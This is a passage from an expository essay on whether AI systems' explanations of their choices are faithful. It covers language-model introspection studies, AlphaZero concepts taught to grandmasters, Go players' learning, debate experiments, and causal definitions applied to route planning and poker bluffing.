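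This training also helped when the models chose for 100 new customers whose preferences the researchers hadn't set. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. These figures are harder to interpret. A model that prefers large condos because most people do can also report that preference because most people have it, without any access to how it made the choice.

### Training a model to explain its own workings

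In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use experiments on a network to get the correct answers for training. In one task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The researchers remove the hint and see whether the model's answer changes. They then train a copy of the model to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is.

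In another task, they replace some of the network's internal activity with activity from a different sentence, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions, and the copy has to predict what the network will say. These are the shares of completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B, a small language model:

| Who predicts | Effect of a hint | Effect of replaced activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 64.0% |
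| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

A model's ordinary explanation of its answer can leave out something that determined the answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the hint made a difference about half the time, but untrained Qwen reported this in only 8.6% of cases.

The comparison with Llama tests for what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer lacks. The trained copy of Qwen predicts Qwen's behavior better than Llama does. But the copy can presumably still work out which answer Qwen would give without the hint, while Llama has to learn Qwen's habits. The copy's advantage is real, but it may come from answering the question again rather than from inspecting how Qwen reached the first answer.

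In a third task, models described what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The older Llama-3-8B did this about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does well when its internal activity resembles that of the model it explains. They warn that people should always check such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

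### What can slip past each test

Every one of these tests can pass a false explanation and fail a true one:

| Test | A false explanation that can pass | A true explanation that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the move | an invented reason that points to the right move | a reason that fits several moves, or that the mask deletes |
| Playing on | correct moves with wrong reasons | a reason that the reader is too weak to turn into moves |
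| Predicting changes | a reason that merely goes along with the real one in all the tested situations | a reason for which the evaluator writes a bad test |
| Stating known weights | weights that the model learned to report separately from learning to use them | a reason that isn't among the attributes in the question |

If the reason given for why the engine castled is the black queen's double attack from d4, a reader in a recovery test could reasonably guess 5.d4 instead, since that move also avoids capturing on e5. As guidance for further play, the reason is useful for only a move or two. The prediction test checks the reason itself. For example, a tester could put White's pawn on c3, where it guards d4, and see whether the engine now captures on e5.

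The fourth test needs a system that can answer questions in words and a cause that the researchers control. A language model that chooses its own chess moves, such as QUEEN, meets the first requirement. To meet the second, researchers could train it to have a secret preference for keeping its bishops or for closed positions, and then ask what it prefers. This would show whether it can report a planted preference, but not whether it reports the reasons it already had.

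### Does the report have the same cause as the choice?

A model that reports its weights accurately might use the same internal information to choose and to report, or training might have given it two separate skills that happen to agree. Plunkett and colleagues say their experiments don't show which is true. The difference matters because two separate skills may stop agreeing in a new situation, and nobody would notice if the report were the only evidence.

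*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model observes its own states. The model's report must depend on something internal that a reader couldn't get from the input alone. The report must also come from a representation of that internal state, rather than directly from the state. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal activity, but nobody would say it observes that activity.

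They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels computed from their own activity, and found that simple classifiers predicted the labels equally well from the input text. Giving a chess decoder the position without the explanation is the same precaution. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against such shortcuts, but note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge about the model rather than observation of the choice as it happens.

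In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They repeated the training on secret weights with Qwen3 models, which have from 0.6 billion to 32 billion adjustable numbers. Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the secret weights and those behind their choices. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the secret weights. Two smaller models ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with the true weights.

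Good choices also came well before good reports. These are the correlations at two stages of a separate training run with the largest model:

| Training steps | Choices and secret weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model chose well enough that someone might have trusted its reports of why it made those choices, but the reports were badly misleading. The training never rewarded accurate reports.

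Removing the trained changes layer by layer showed that the later version depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network than the earlier version had. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put its preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for its existing language abilities to use them. In support of this, a medium-sized model that couldn't report its weights got much better at it when they confined training to the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

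They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of a single new customer. In each pair, one model started from the early version and the other from the later version. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The similarity between these two lists of contributions, which is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.34 for the models whose reports were accurate and 0.08 for the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the models whose reports were accurate, but on layer 49 in the others.

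This test doesn't require anyone to read the reports or know whether they are true, so it could in principle work where the right answer is unknown. But all the accurate models started from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so the similarity score may partly reflect some other difference between the two versions. A stronger test would use accurate and inaccurate models with the same starting point, and decisions more complex than a sum of five weighted numbers.

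## Can people learn what the system knows?

The probes that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero can't find ideas that chess players have never named, and a language model that learned its chess vocabulary from human annotators is unlikely to describe them. People may still be able to learn these ideas from examples, as chess students do from sets of puzzles on one theme. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for unnamed concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

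### Finding a concept without a name

The method starts from AlphaZero's search, which selects the line of play with better values and rejects others. A chess player wants to know what makes that line better. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, lists three possible explanations for the choice. The chosen line may increase something useful, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoid something harmful, such as losing a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary because the lines are about equally good. To exclude arbitrary choices, the researchers ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

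For the rest, they assume that a single concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal activity. They find v by solving this problem:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ holds the n numbers in one layer of the network after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ holds the corresponding numbers for a rejected line. Keeping the L1 norm of v (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) small makes most entries zero, as in the probes for known concepts. If the chosen line avoids something, the inequality points the other way.

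Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a v made entirely of zeros satisfies every constraint. A working version has to demand some minimum gap between the two lines. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has only three numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, step 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Chosen line, step 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
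| Rejected line, step 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The direction v = (1, 0, 0) puts the chosen line ahead by 1 at both steps, and no direction with a smaller norm does. The second number is the same for both lines at step 1, and the third is higher for the rejected line at step 1 but higher for the chosen line at step 2. The "concept" is whatever the first number measures, and the calculation doesn't provide a name for it.

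The researchers searched far larger layers, so a great many directions can separate two short lines. They added constraints from rejected lines that branch off later, but still expected many of the resulting vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position.

The researchers also tested whether concept vectors affect AlphaZero's play. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme in the network's activity improved AlphaZero's results on puzzles with that theme, but this test used themes that people had already labelled. The evidence that the new concepts drive AlphaZero's choices is weaker, because it consists mostly of their agreement with the options its search ranks higher.

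### Teachable and new

*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) describes where the new concepts came from. AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. The researchers picked out 3,974 positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Both versions were stronger than any human, so what the better one had learned in between was a good place to look for unfamiliar ideas.

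The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept:

1. Find other positions in AlphaZero's games that satisfy the concept's constraints. The researchers call these prototypes.
2. Choose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them.
3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
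4. Measure how often the two agree on the remaining prototypes.

Students that trained on prototypes improved much more than those that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that takes at least 10,000 training steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter is for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from each set:

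novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed only if this value was positive for every number of directions tested. This requirement removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

A positive score means that the vector fits patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. Humans may still know the idea, since a grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely get to play it. The grandmasters in the study solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching.

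### The grandmasters' scores

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the published scores are anonymous. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after. They never gave the concepts names or definitions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

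| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Everyone improved, though the fourth player did so by only one puzzle. The paper gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15.

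Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. An average gain of 0.85 over 13 concepts is a total of 11 puzzles, and with eight rises, three ties and two falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement but much weaker.

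The larger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut confirms that it included no test on a concept the players hadn't seen. They may therefore have learned something general, such as to distrust the natural move and look for one an engine would play. She replies that these players already work with engines constantly, and that a general improvement would be valuable too. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the players learned the specific concepts. The student networks did have such a comparison, using random positions. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would involve showing some of them AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles and giving everyone the same final test.

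### One pawn on h6

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles before the teaching, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead, and if Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that the black pawn is on h6.

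Schut and colleagues explain the detour by a line in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but if the pawn is still on its starting square, White is lost. This is a very good contrastive explanation, because anyone can check it by comparing two boards that differ only in the position of one pawn.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster gave a different reason. With the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn works less well, and White can target the h6 pawn with a kingside advance. AlphaZero's main continuation doesn't include the queen sacrifice, so this reason may be closer to what decided the move, though both may have contributed. One could test this by blocking the sacrifice line in the search and checking whether AlphaZero still prefers g5, but the published analysis relies on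 reading the lines.

In another early puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 and prepares to push a pawn away from its own king. In the final test, the grandmaster correctly found a bishop move that ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn, and another that discourages a pawn advance. To explain what these moves have in common, the researchers describe plans that improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, but they add that the exact connection may not be clear. Chess players call stopping the opponent's plans in advance "prophylaxis". The word fits these examples, but it also fits thousands of positions that have nothing else in common with them.

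### The players supplied the words

People wrote all the sentences in this experiment, using moves and lines that AlphaZero generated. Schut and colleagues say they showed lines partly because programs that generate descriptions can fail. They also argue that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble existing ones, because words refer to existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

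Schut compares this to the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no exact English translation, although "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth" help to convey it. Similarly, the researchers linked each new concept to human concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The concept in the bishop puzzle was linked most strongly to space and recapturing. But the complete map contains about 181,000 links, or 29% of all possible ones. With so many links, a link to "space" does little to show how this concept differs from the others.

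Another of the preprint's examples shows that a player can find the right move without seeing the whole idea behind it. Before the teaching, a grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4, but afterwards admitted missing a subtle queen move in AlphaZero's plan. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could keep an extra pawn by moving a rook to c5. AlphaZero's line allows this because the rook is badly placed there. In the final test, by contrast, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one and got no credit.

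The study therefore gives some hope that people can learn from a system that can't explain its choices, but it doesn't supply a verbal explanation of them. A grandmaster's summary is a hypothesis about AlphaZero, though an unusually well-informed one. A useful next step would be to give other grandmasters only that summary and see how many of the new puzzles they solve. If they did as well as players who had seen the lines, the summary would have conveyed what could be taught. Schut and colleagues instead suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

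### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more players, although nobody controlled what they studied. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to compare the expected win rate after each human move with the win rate after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions.

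Memorizing a program's moves could produce both results. A copied move scores well because a similar program does the scoring, and it is novel because no professional had played it before. Two other findings fit this explanation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. And across nearly 70,000 professional games, the variety of opening sequences fell after the programs arrived, which can happen even when moves are novel if players all adopt the same ones.

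Comparing what players had access to at different times can help separate imitation from deeper learning. From 2016, players could replay AlphaGo's games, but they couldn't run a strong free program themselves until early 2017. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analyses 1.3 million professional moves and concludes that players learned once they could observe a program's reasoning, rather than only its actions. "Reasoning" here means the program's candidate moves, estimated win rates and expected continuations, with no explanation in words.

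*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarizes a natural experiment involving Korean Go players doing military service. These players had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, whereas professionals with access did. A general trend in Go is therefore a less likely cause of the professionals' improvement, though military service may also have left players less time to practice.

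Even if access to a program caused the improvement, it is hard to tell which part of that access helped. Someone who owns a program can see its expected continuations, but can also check every move of every game within seconds. Henrik Karlsson, an essayist who has written about these studies, doubts that visible reasoning is the explanation. The programs may have helped mainly by providing an enormous number of examples. Strong players who study long variations and relate them to positions they know are probably doing more than copying, but the records of their games can't show how much more. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same positions and recommended moves, but show only one group the continuations.

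Chess has no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. The neural engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, even though Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style. One possible reason is that chess professionals had already been studying with superhuman engines for more than a decade, while Go professionals had nothing similar before 2017.

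### Advice with and without reasons

If a written reason is useful, people should do better with a recommended move and a reason than with the move alone. The student study of o3's chess texts can't show this, because the students who got no text didn't get the recommended move either. In 2020, Devleena Das and Sonia Chernova tested automatically generated reasons for chess moves over several days and found that the reasons improved people's play significantly more than two baselines did. So generated reasons can teach chess, whether or not they accurately describe why the engine chose the move.

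When an adviser is sometimes wrong, its explanations also need to help people notice its mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2021 with tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

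Conflicting advisers might fix this, since each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes. Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. People answered a question about a long text they hadn't read, given one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but short extracts that other people had selected from the text did.

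Later experiments let the advisers argue over several rounds and support their claims with quotations the judge could trust. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, human judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate between two advisers, compared with 74% after a conversation with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. So reasons can improve judgement as well as confidence. The contrast with the 2022 result suggests that judges do better when they can hear replies and rely on the evidence, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

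In chess, a line of moves is the closest thing to a genuine quotation. Even a weak player can check that the moves are legal and follow them on a board. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong played a few informal games in which a weak player took advice from stronger players, some of whom were secretly trying to make the weak player lose. These games are too few and too informal to establish how well this works. The weak player still has to judge the positions where the advisers' lines end, which may be exactly what the player needed advice about.

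## Why does a decision under uncertainty resist a single reason?

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so a player who doubts an adviser's line of moves can follow it to a definite position. A program that plans deliveries or plays poker has to act before it knows what will happen, so it weighs several possible outcomes, most of which never occur. This makes its reasons hard to state, even if it contains no neural network and its arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

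Such programs commonly choose the option with the best expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery planner has two routes. The safe route always costs 10. The fast route costs 8, but ice, a rockfall and a closed bridge each have an independent 0.1 chance of adding 15. Its expected cost is

8 + 3 × 0.1 × 15 = 12.5

so the planner takes the safe route. These are the possible results of taking the fast one:

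| Hazards that occur | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 8 |
| One | 0.243 | 23 |
| Two | 0.027 | 38 |
| All three | 0.001 | 53 |

On 73% of days the fast route would have been cheaper. A driver who finds clear roads and an open bridge can fairly say that the safe route cost 2 more. Over 1,000 trips, though, the safe route costs 10,000 and the fast one about 12,500, so "It took the cheaper route" is true on average but not on most days.

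### Three questions in one "because"

Now suppose the ice has melted and a crew has secured the rocks, leaving only the bridge as a hazard. The fast route's expected cost falls to 9.5 and the planner takes it. The bridge turns out to be closed, and the trip costs 23. Someone who asks "why?" may want to know any of these things:

- Why did the planner choose the fast route? Its expected cost was 9.5, against 10 for the safe route.
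- Why did the trip cost 23? The bridge was closed.
- Was it a good choice, given what the planner knew? Yes, if 0.1 was a reasonable estimate for the bridge.

The explanation "It chose badly because the bridge was closed" treats the cause of a bad outcome as a fault in the choice. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found this mistake even among people who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. Participants rated the same medical decision or gamble more favourably when it turned out well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias. A person who judges a planner's explanations after seeing the results will probably find the reasons for lucky choices more convincing.

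In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern separate what caused a result from what the agent could have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullets bears full responsibility for the death and the others bear none. Yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame averages responsibility over the situations the agent thinks possible. They add that what the agent should have known may matter more than what it did know. If a public notice had put the chance of a closed bridge at 0.3, the fast route's expected cost would have been 12.5. A planner that ignored the notice would then have chosen badly even on a day when the bridge was open.

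### No hazard decides the choice alone

With all three hazards back in place, the planner chooses the safe route again. The usual legal test for a cause is to ask whether the result would have happened "but for" that factor. Here one can apply it by deleting hazards from the planner's model and running it again:

| Hazards deleted | Expected cost of the fast route | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | safe |
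| Any one | 11 | safe |
| Any two | 9.5 | fast |
| All three | 8 | fast |

Deleting the ice alone doesn't change the planner's choice, and neither does deleting only the rockfall or only the bridge. By this test no hazard caused the choice, although the planner would have taken the fast route if there were no hazards. Deleting chess pieces one at a time had the same problem when two knights guarded one square. Shapley values would give each hazard a third of the credit, which is fair, but a road crew couldn't learn from them that clearing only the ice would leave the choice unchanged.

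Some other facts do pass the test. If the safe route had cost 13, the planner would have taken the fast one, so the price of 10 is a but-for cause. But someone who asks about the route probably wants to know what is wrong with the fast one. *Plural causes*, by Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, gives the example that people blame a forest fire on lightning rather than on the oxygen in the air, though they know the fire needed both.

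### What the formal definitions add

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, developed an influential definition of an "actual cause", meaning the cause of a particular event rather than a general tendency. They represent the situation as variables connected by equations. In the route example, each hazard is a variable with two values, depending on whether the planner's model includes that risk. The equation is that the planner takes the safe route if at least two of the three are present. In outline, a set of facts is a cause of the choice if it meets these conditions:

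1. The facts are true, and the planner did make the choice.
2. Changing the facts would change the choice, if necessary with some other variables fixed at permitted values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The definition has three versions, which differ over the values permitted in condition 2:

| Version | Values permitted for the other variables | Causes among the hazards |
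|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) and updated (2005) | values they didn't actually have, with some restrictions | each hazard separately |
| Modified (2015) | only the values they actually had | each of the three pairs |

The original and updated versions let us imagine that there is no rockfall risk. The fast route then costs 11 with the ice and 9.5 without it, so the ice decides the choice and counts as a cause. The modified version doesn't allow this, because the rockfall risk is real. Under that version, the choice changes only if we remove two hazards together, so the causes are ice and rockfall, ice and bridge, and rockfall and bridge, while a single hazard is only "part of a cause".

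The versions differ because earlier ones gave wrong answers on some examples. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Under the but-for test, her throw isn't a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If we imagine that Billy didn't throw, Suzy's throw counts as a cause, as it should. But allowing too many imagined changes creates false causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a prisoner who dies because C loads and fires a gun. A had loaded another gun for B, who never fired it. The original version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have been decisive if B had fired and C hadn't.

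The updated version excludes A by requiring the prisoner to die even if only some of the imagined changes happen, but it has odd results of its own. When a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, it counts the two voters for the loser as causes of the victory only if the ballot also lists a third candidate who gets no votes. The modified version avoids this by considering only what actually happened. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and researchers are still proposing new ones. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025), for example, proposes a definition that also covers models where the same causes can have different effects.

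The disagreement about the route is partly about words. Halpern suggests that "part of a cause" in the modified version corresponds to what people ordinarily call a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds that, on this reading, the updated and modified versions disagree about only three of the examples in his paper. But the grouping matters to someone who acts on the explanation. A road crew told that "the ice was a cause" may clear the ice and expect the planner to change its route. A crew told that the cause was "the ice and the rockfall together" will correctly expect that clearing both is enough, but may wrongly conclude that the bridge is irrelevant.

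### The causes multiply

Suppose the total risk stays the same but comes from more and smaller hazards. With 10 hazards, for example, each has a 0.1 chance of adding 4.5, and the fast route's expected cost is still 12.5. The number of causes under the modified definition rises quickly:

| Hazards | Deletions needed to change the choice | Sets that count as causes | Responsibility of each hazard |
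|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4 | 15 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 6 | 210 | 1/6 |
| 20 | 12 | 125,970 | 1/12 |
| 30 | 17 | about 120 million | 1/17 |

If there are n equal hazards and the choice changes once r are removed, every set of r hazards is a cause, and there are n! / (r!(n − r)!) such sets. The last column is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the hazard decisive. They developed it for cases such as an 11–0 vote, where five voters must switch sides before a sixth can change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

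An explanation can be short even when there are many causes. "Any 12 of these 20 hazards" describes all 125,970 sets in six words, because the hazards are interchangeable. If the hazards have different probabilities and penalties, some sets of four may change the choice while some sets of ten don't, and there may be no short way to describe which. Algorithms that compute causes for planners then need a rule for choosing which sets to show.

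Another approach looks for the smallest set of facts that guarantees the result, rather than the smallest change that would prevent it. *What caused what?* (2017) applies this to a vote among five people with a complicated rule. It finds two sets of votes that would each have been enough, and does not determine which set was the cause. In the route example, any two hazards are enough to make the planner choose the safe route, so this approach also leaves the three pairs tied.

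### Why did it bluff this time?

The planner would make the same choice every time it faced the same numbers, but a good poker player would vary the bets, because an opponent who can predict them will exploit them. Poker programs therefore use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

Ferguson and Ferguson analyse the simplest case in *The Endgame in Poker*. On the last round of betting, one player has a hand that is certain either to win or to lose, and the opponent can't tell which. The pot contains P. The player may check or bet B. If the player checks, the better hand takes the pot. If the player bets, the opponent may fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. The player always bets with a winning hand and sometimes bluffs by betting with a losing one.

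Let x be the share of the player's bets that are bluffs. If the opponent calls, she gains P + B against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand. Folding gains and loses nothing from this point. She is indifferent between the two when

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B = 0

x = B / (P + 2B)

For a bet the size of the pot (B = P), x is one third. For a bet of half the pot, x is one quarter, and for a bet of twice the pot, x is two fifths.

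Suppose a player bets 100 into a pot of 100. If half the player's bets are bluffs, the opponent gains 50 on average by calling, so she should always call. If only a fifth are bluffs, she loses 40 on average by calling, so she should always fold, and the player's winning hands never earn more than the pot. If a third are bluffs, she gains nothing on average by either calling or folding.

A poker program bluffs at a particular rate because the opponent could profit by always calling if it bluffed more, and could safely fold every time if it bluffed less. The program may reach this rate by trial and error over many games, without solving any equation. The explanation still holds if losses from bluffing too much or too little pushed the program to that rate.

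*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a player who has the better hand a quarter of the time and may bet the size of the pot. With a losing hand, this player should bluff one time in six. A program could do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 whenever it has a losing hand, and betting if the number is below 1/6. If it drew 0.12, for example, it would bet.

Betting and checking have the same expected value here, so expected value can't explain why the program bet. An opponent who plays well will fold half the time against a pot-sized bet, so the bluff wins 100 half the time and loses 100 half the time. Its average is zero, the same as checking and giving up the pot. The cards don't explain the bet either, because the program would have bet for certain with a winning hand, and a losing hand made the bet less likely. The program bet because it had a one in six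 probability of bluffing and its random draw, 0.12, fell below that. If it had drawn 0.30, it would have checked. The draw is therefore a but-for cause of the bluff, but not the kind of reason people want from an explanation. Saying that the program "sensed weakness" would be false even if the opponent folded.

### Where the simple poker answer stops

The formula assumes that winning hands are not too common. Ferguson and Ferguson show that if the player has a winning hand with probability at least (P + B)/(P + 2B), or two thirds for a pot-sized bet, the player should always bet and the opponent should always fold. The definite answer to "Why did it bluff?" is then that the opponent loses on average by calling, however often the player bluffs.

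The bluffing share also changes if there is another round of betting to come. If the player can make a pot-sized bet on each of two rounds and has a winning hand no more than four ninths of the time, the player bluffs more often on the first round and gives up some of those bluffs on the second. Ferguson and Ferguson's probabilities imply that bluffs make up five ninths of first-round bets and one third of second-round bets. Someone who knows only the one-round formula would think the program was bluffing far too much on the first round.

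A matching formula gives the opponent's correct calling probability as P/(P + B), which is a half for a pot-sized bet. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) tested this on 100,000 random games in which both players could have hands of various strengths. The stronger the bettor's possible hands were compared with the caller's, the less often the caller should have called, so the formula is only a first approximation in such games.

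A player's cards can also provide a reason for bluffing when losing hands differ in strength. In *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026), hand strength lies on a continuous scale, and bluffing and checking are equally good with a certain borderline hand. A weaker hand is less likely to win after a check, so bluffing is better. "It bluffed because the hand was too weak to win otherwise" is therefore true and specific to the cards. The size of the bluff may still have no such reason, because the player is indifferent among the allowed sizes.

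### When a short reason is true

One factor can dominate. Suppose the ice has a 0.1 chance of adding 35, while the rockfall and the bridge each have a 0.1 chance of adding 5. The fast route's expected cost is again 12.5. Without the ice, it is 9, and the planner takes the fast route. Without the rockfall and the bridge, it is still 11.5, and the planner stays on the safe route. "Because of the ice" is a good explanation here, as a single hazard is whenever removing it changes the choice and removing all the others together doesn't.

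Even then, the definitions may give different answers about the smaller factors. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. A is a cause under every version, and B isn't one under the modified version. Under the other versions, whether B is a cause depends on what else A could have done. B is a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, because B's 60 could then have determined whether the fish died.

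A contrastive question can also have a one-factor answer, but only if the two cases differ in one decisive respect. "Why the safe route rather than the fast one?" is contrastive, but if the fast route has three equal hazards, no single hazard is the answer. "Why the safe route today, when the system took the fast one yesterday?" is easier to answer. If yesterday's only risk was the bridge and today's forecast adds ice, the ice alone explains why the fast route's expected cost has risen from 9.5 to 11.

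What the listener already knows can have the same effect. In the second part of their paper, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that the listener isn't sure of and that would be an actual cause if it were true. With all three hazards present, someone who knows only about the bridge will expect the fast route. Mentioning the ice is enough to justify the safe route to them, but someone who knows of no hazards needs to hear about two.

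In the original route example, the most useful short reason is probably a summary, the total expected cost of the hazards. If the model includes a variable for this total, its value is 4.5, and any value below 2 would have made the planner take the fast route. The total is therefore a but-for cause by itself, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition. Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim is true only relative to a model. Here the total reflects a step the planner performs, since it adds up the hazards before comparing the routes. The summary works only if the hazards affect the choice solely through their total. If the planner had a separate rule against icy roads, the summary would leave out a factor that could decide the route.

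People seem comfortable with causes of this kind. In Konuk and colleagues' experiment, 356 people saw a player draw a coloured ball from each of three urns in a game that required only two to win, the same structure as the route example. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%. Participants rated the 5% and 95% urns about equally as causes of the win. Adding up individual ratings would therefore give each urn about the same total when paired with the 50% urn. But participants rated the pair with the 95% urn clearly higher, so they apparently judged each pair as a cause in its own right. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo found that people will accept both a general property and the specific facts behind it as causes. These experiments measure what people find plausible, not whether a summary accurately reflects a planner's calculation.

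"Several small risks" is a true summary of why the planner avoided the fast route, but a road crew can't use it to tell whether clearing the ice would help. "Three risks that add 1.5 each, on a route that saves 2" is hardly longer, and it lets the crew work out that they need to clear two of the risks.

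## Which methods explain decisions that weigh chance, and how well?

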